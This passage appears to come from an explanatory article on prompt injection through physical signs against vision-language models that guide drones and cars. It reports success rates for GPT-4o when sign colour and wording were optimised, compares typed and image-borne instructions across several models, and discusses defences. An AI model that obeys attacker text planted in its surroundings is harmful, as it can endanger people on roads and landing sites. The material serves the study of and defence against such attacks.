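Some signs in the study gave the model false evidence instead of an order. One said that a roof was safe, and another put the name of a police department on an ordinary car. A person might believe the police sign too. The vehicle-finding task is therefore more like the apple with an "iPod" label than the driving task is.

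The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, though both contributed. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6.3% of the time when the researchers optimised only the colours, 25.5% when they optimised only the wording and kept the colours plain, and 72.8% when they optimised both. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in their examples, which would be hard to explain by matching spelling alone.

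Models follow an attacker's instructions in typed text as well as in images. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compared the two. Typed instructions worked about five times as often as those in images on GPT-4o and about twice as often on Claude, while Qwen3-VL and Mistral followed both about equally often. The image encoder gives the attacker another way to deliver an instruction, but the language model determines whether the system follows it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, because language models cannot reliably separate legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

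Preventing a model from reading text would block attacks that use signs, but it would also make a car miss a real detour notice or a road worker's handheld sign. Checking who wrote each message might work in a home with a few known users, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to check whether an instruction is appropriate to the surroundings and the task. A human driver does this when a sign says to proceed but people are still on the crossing.
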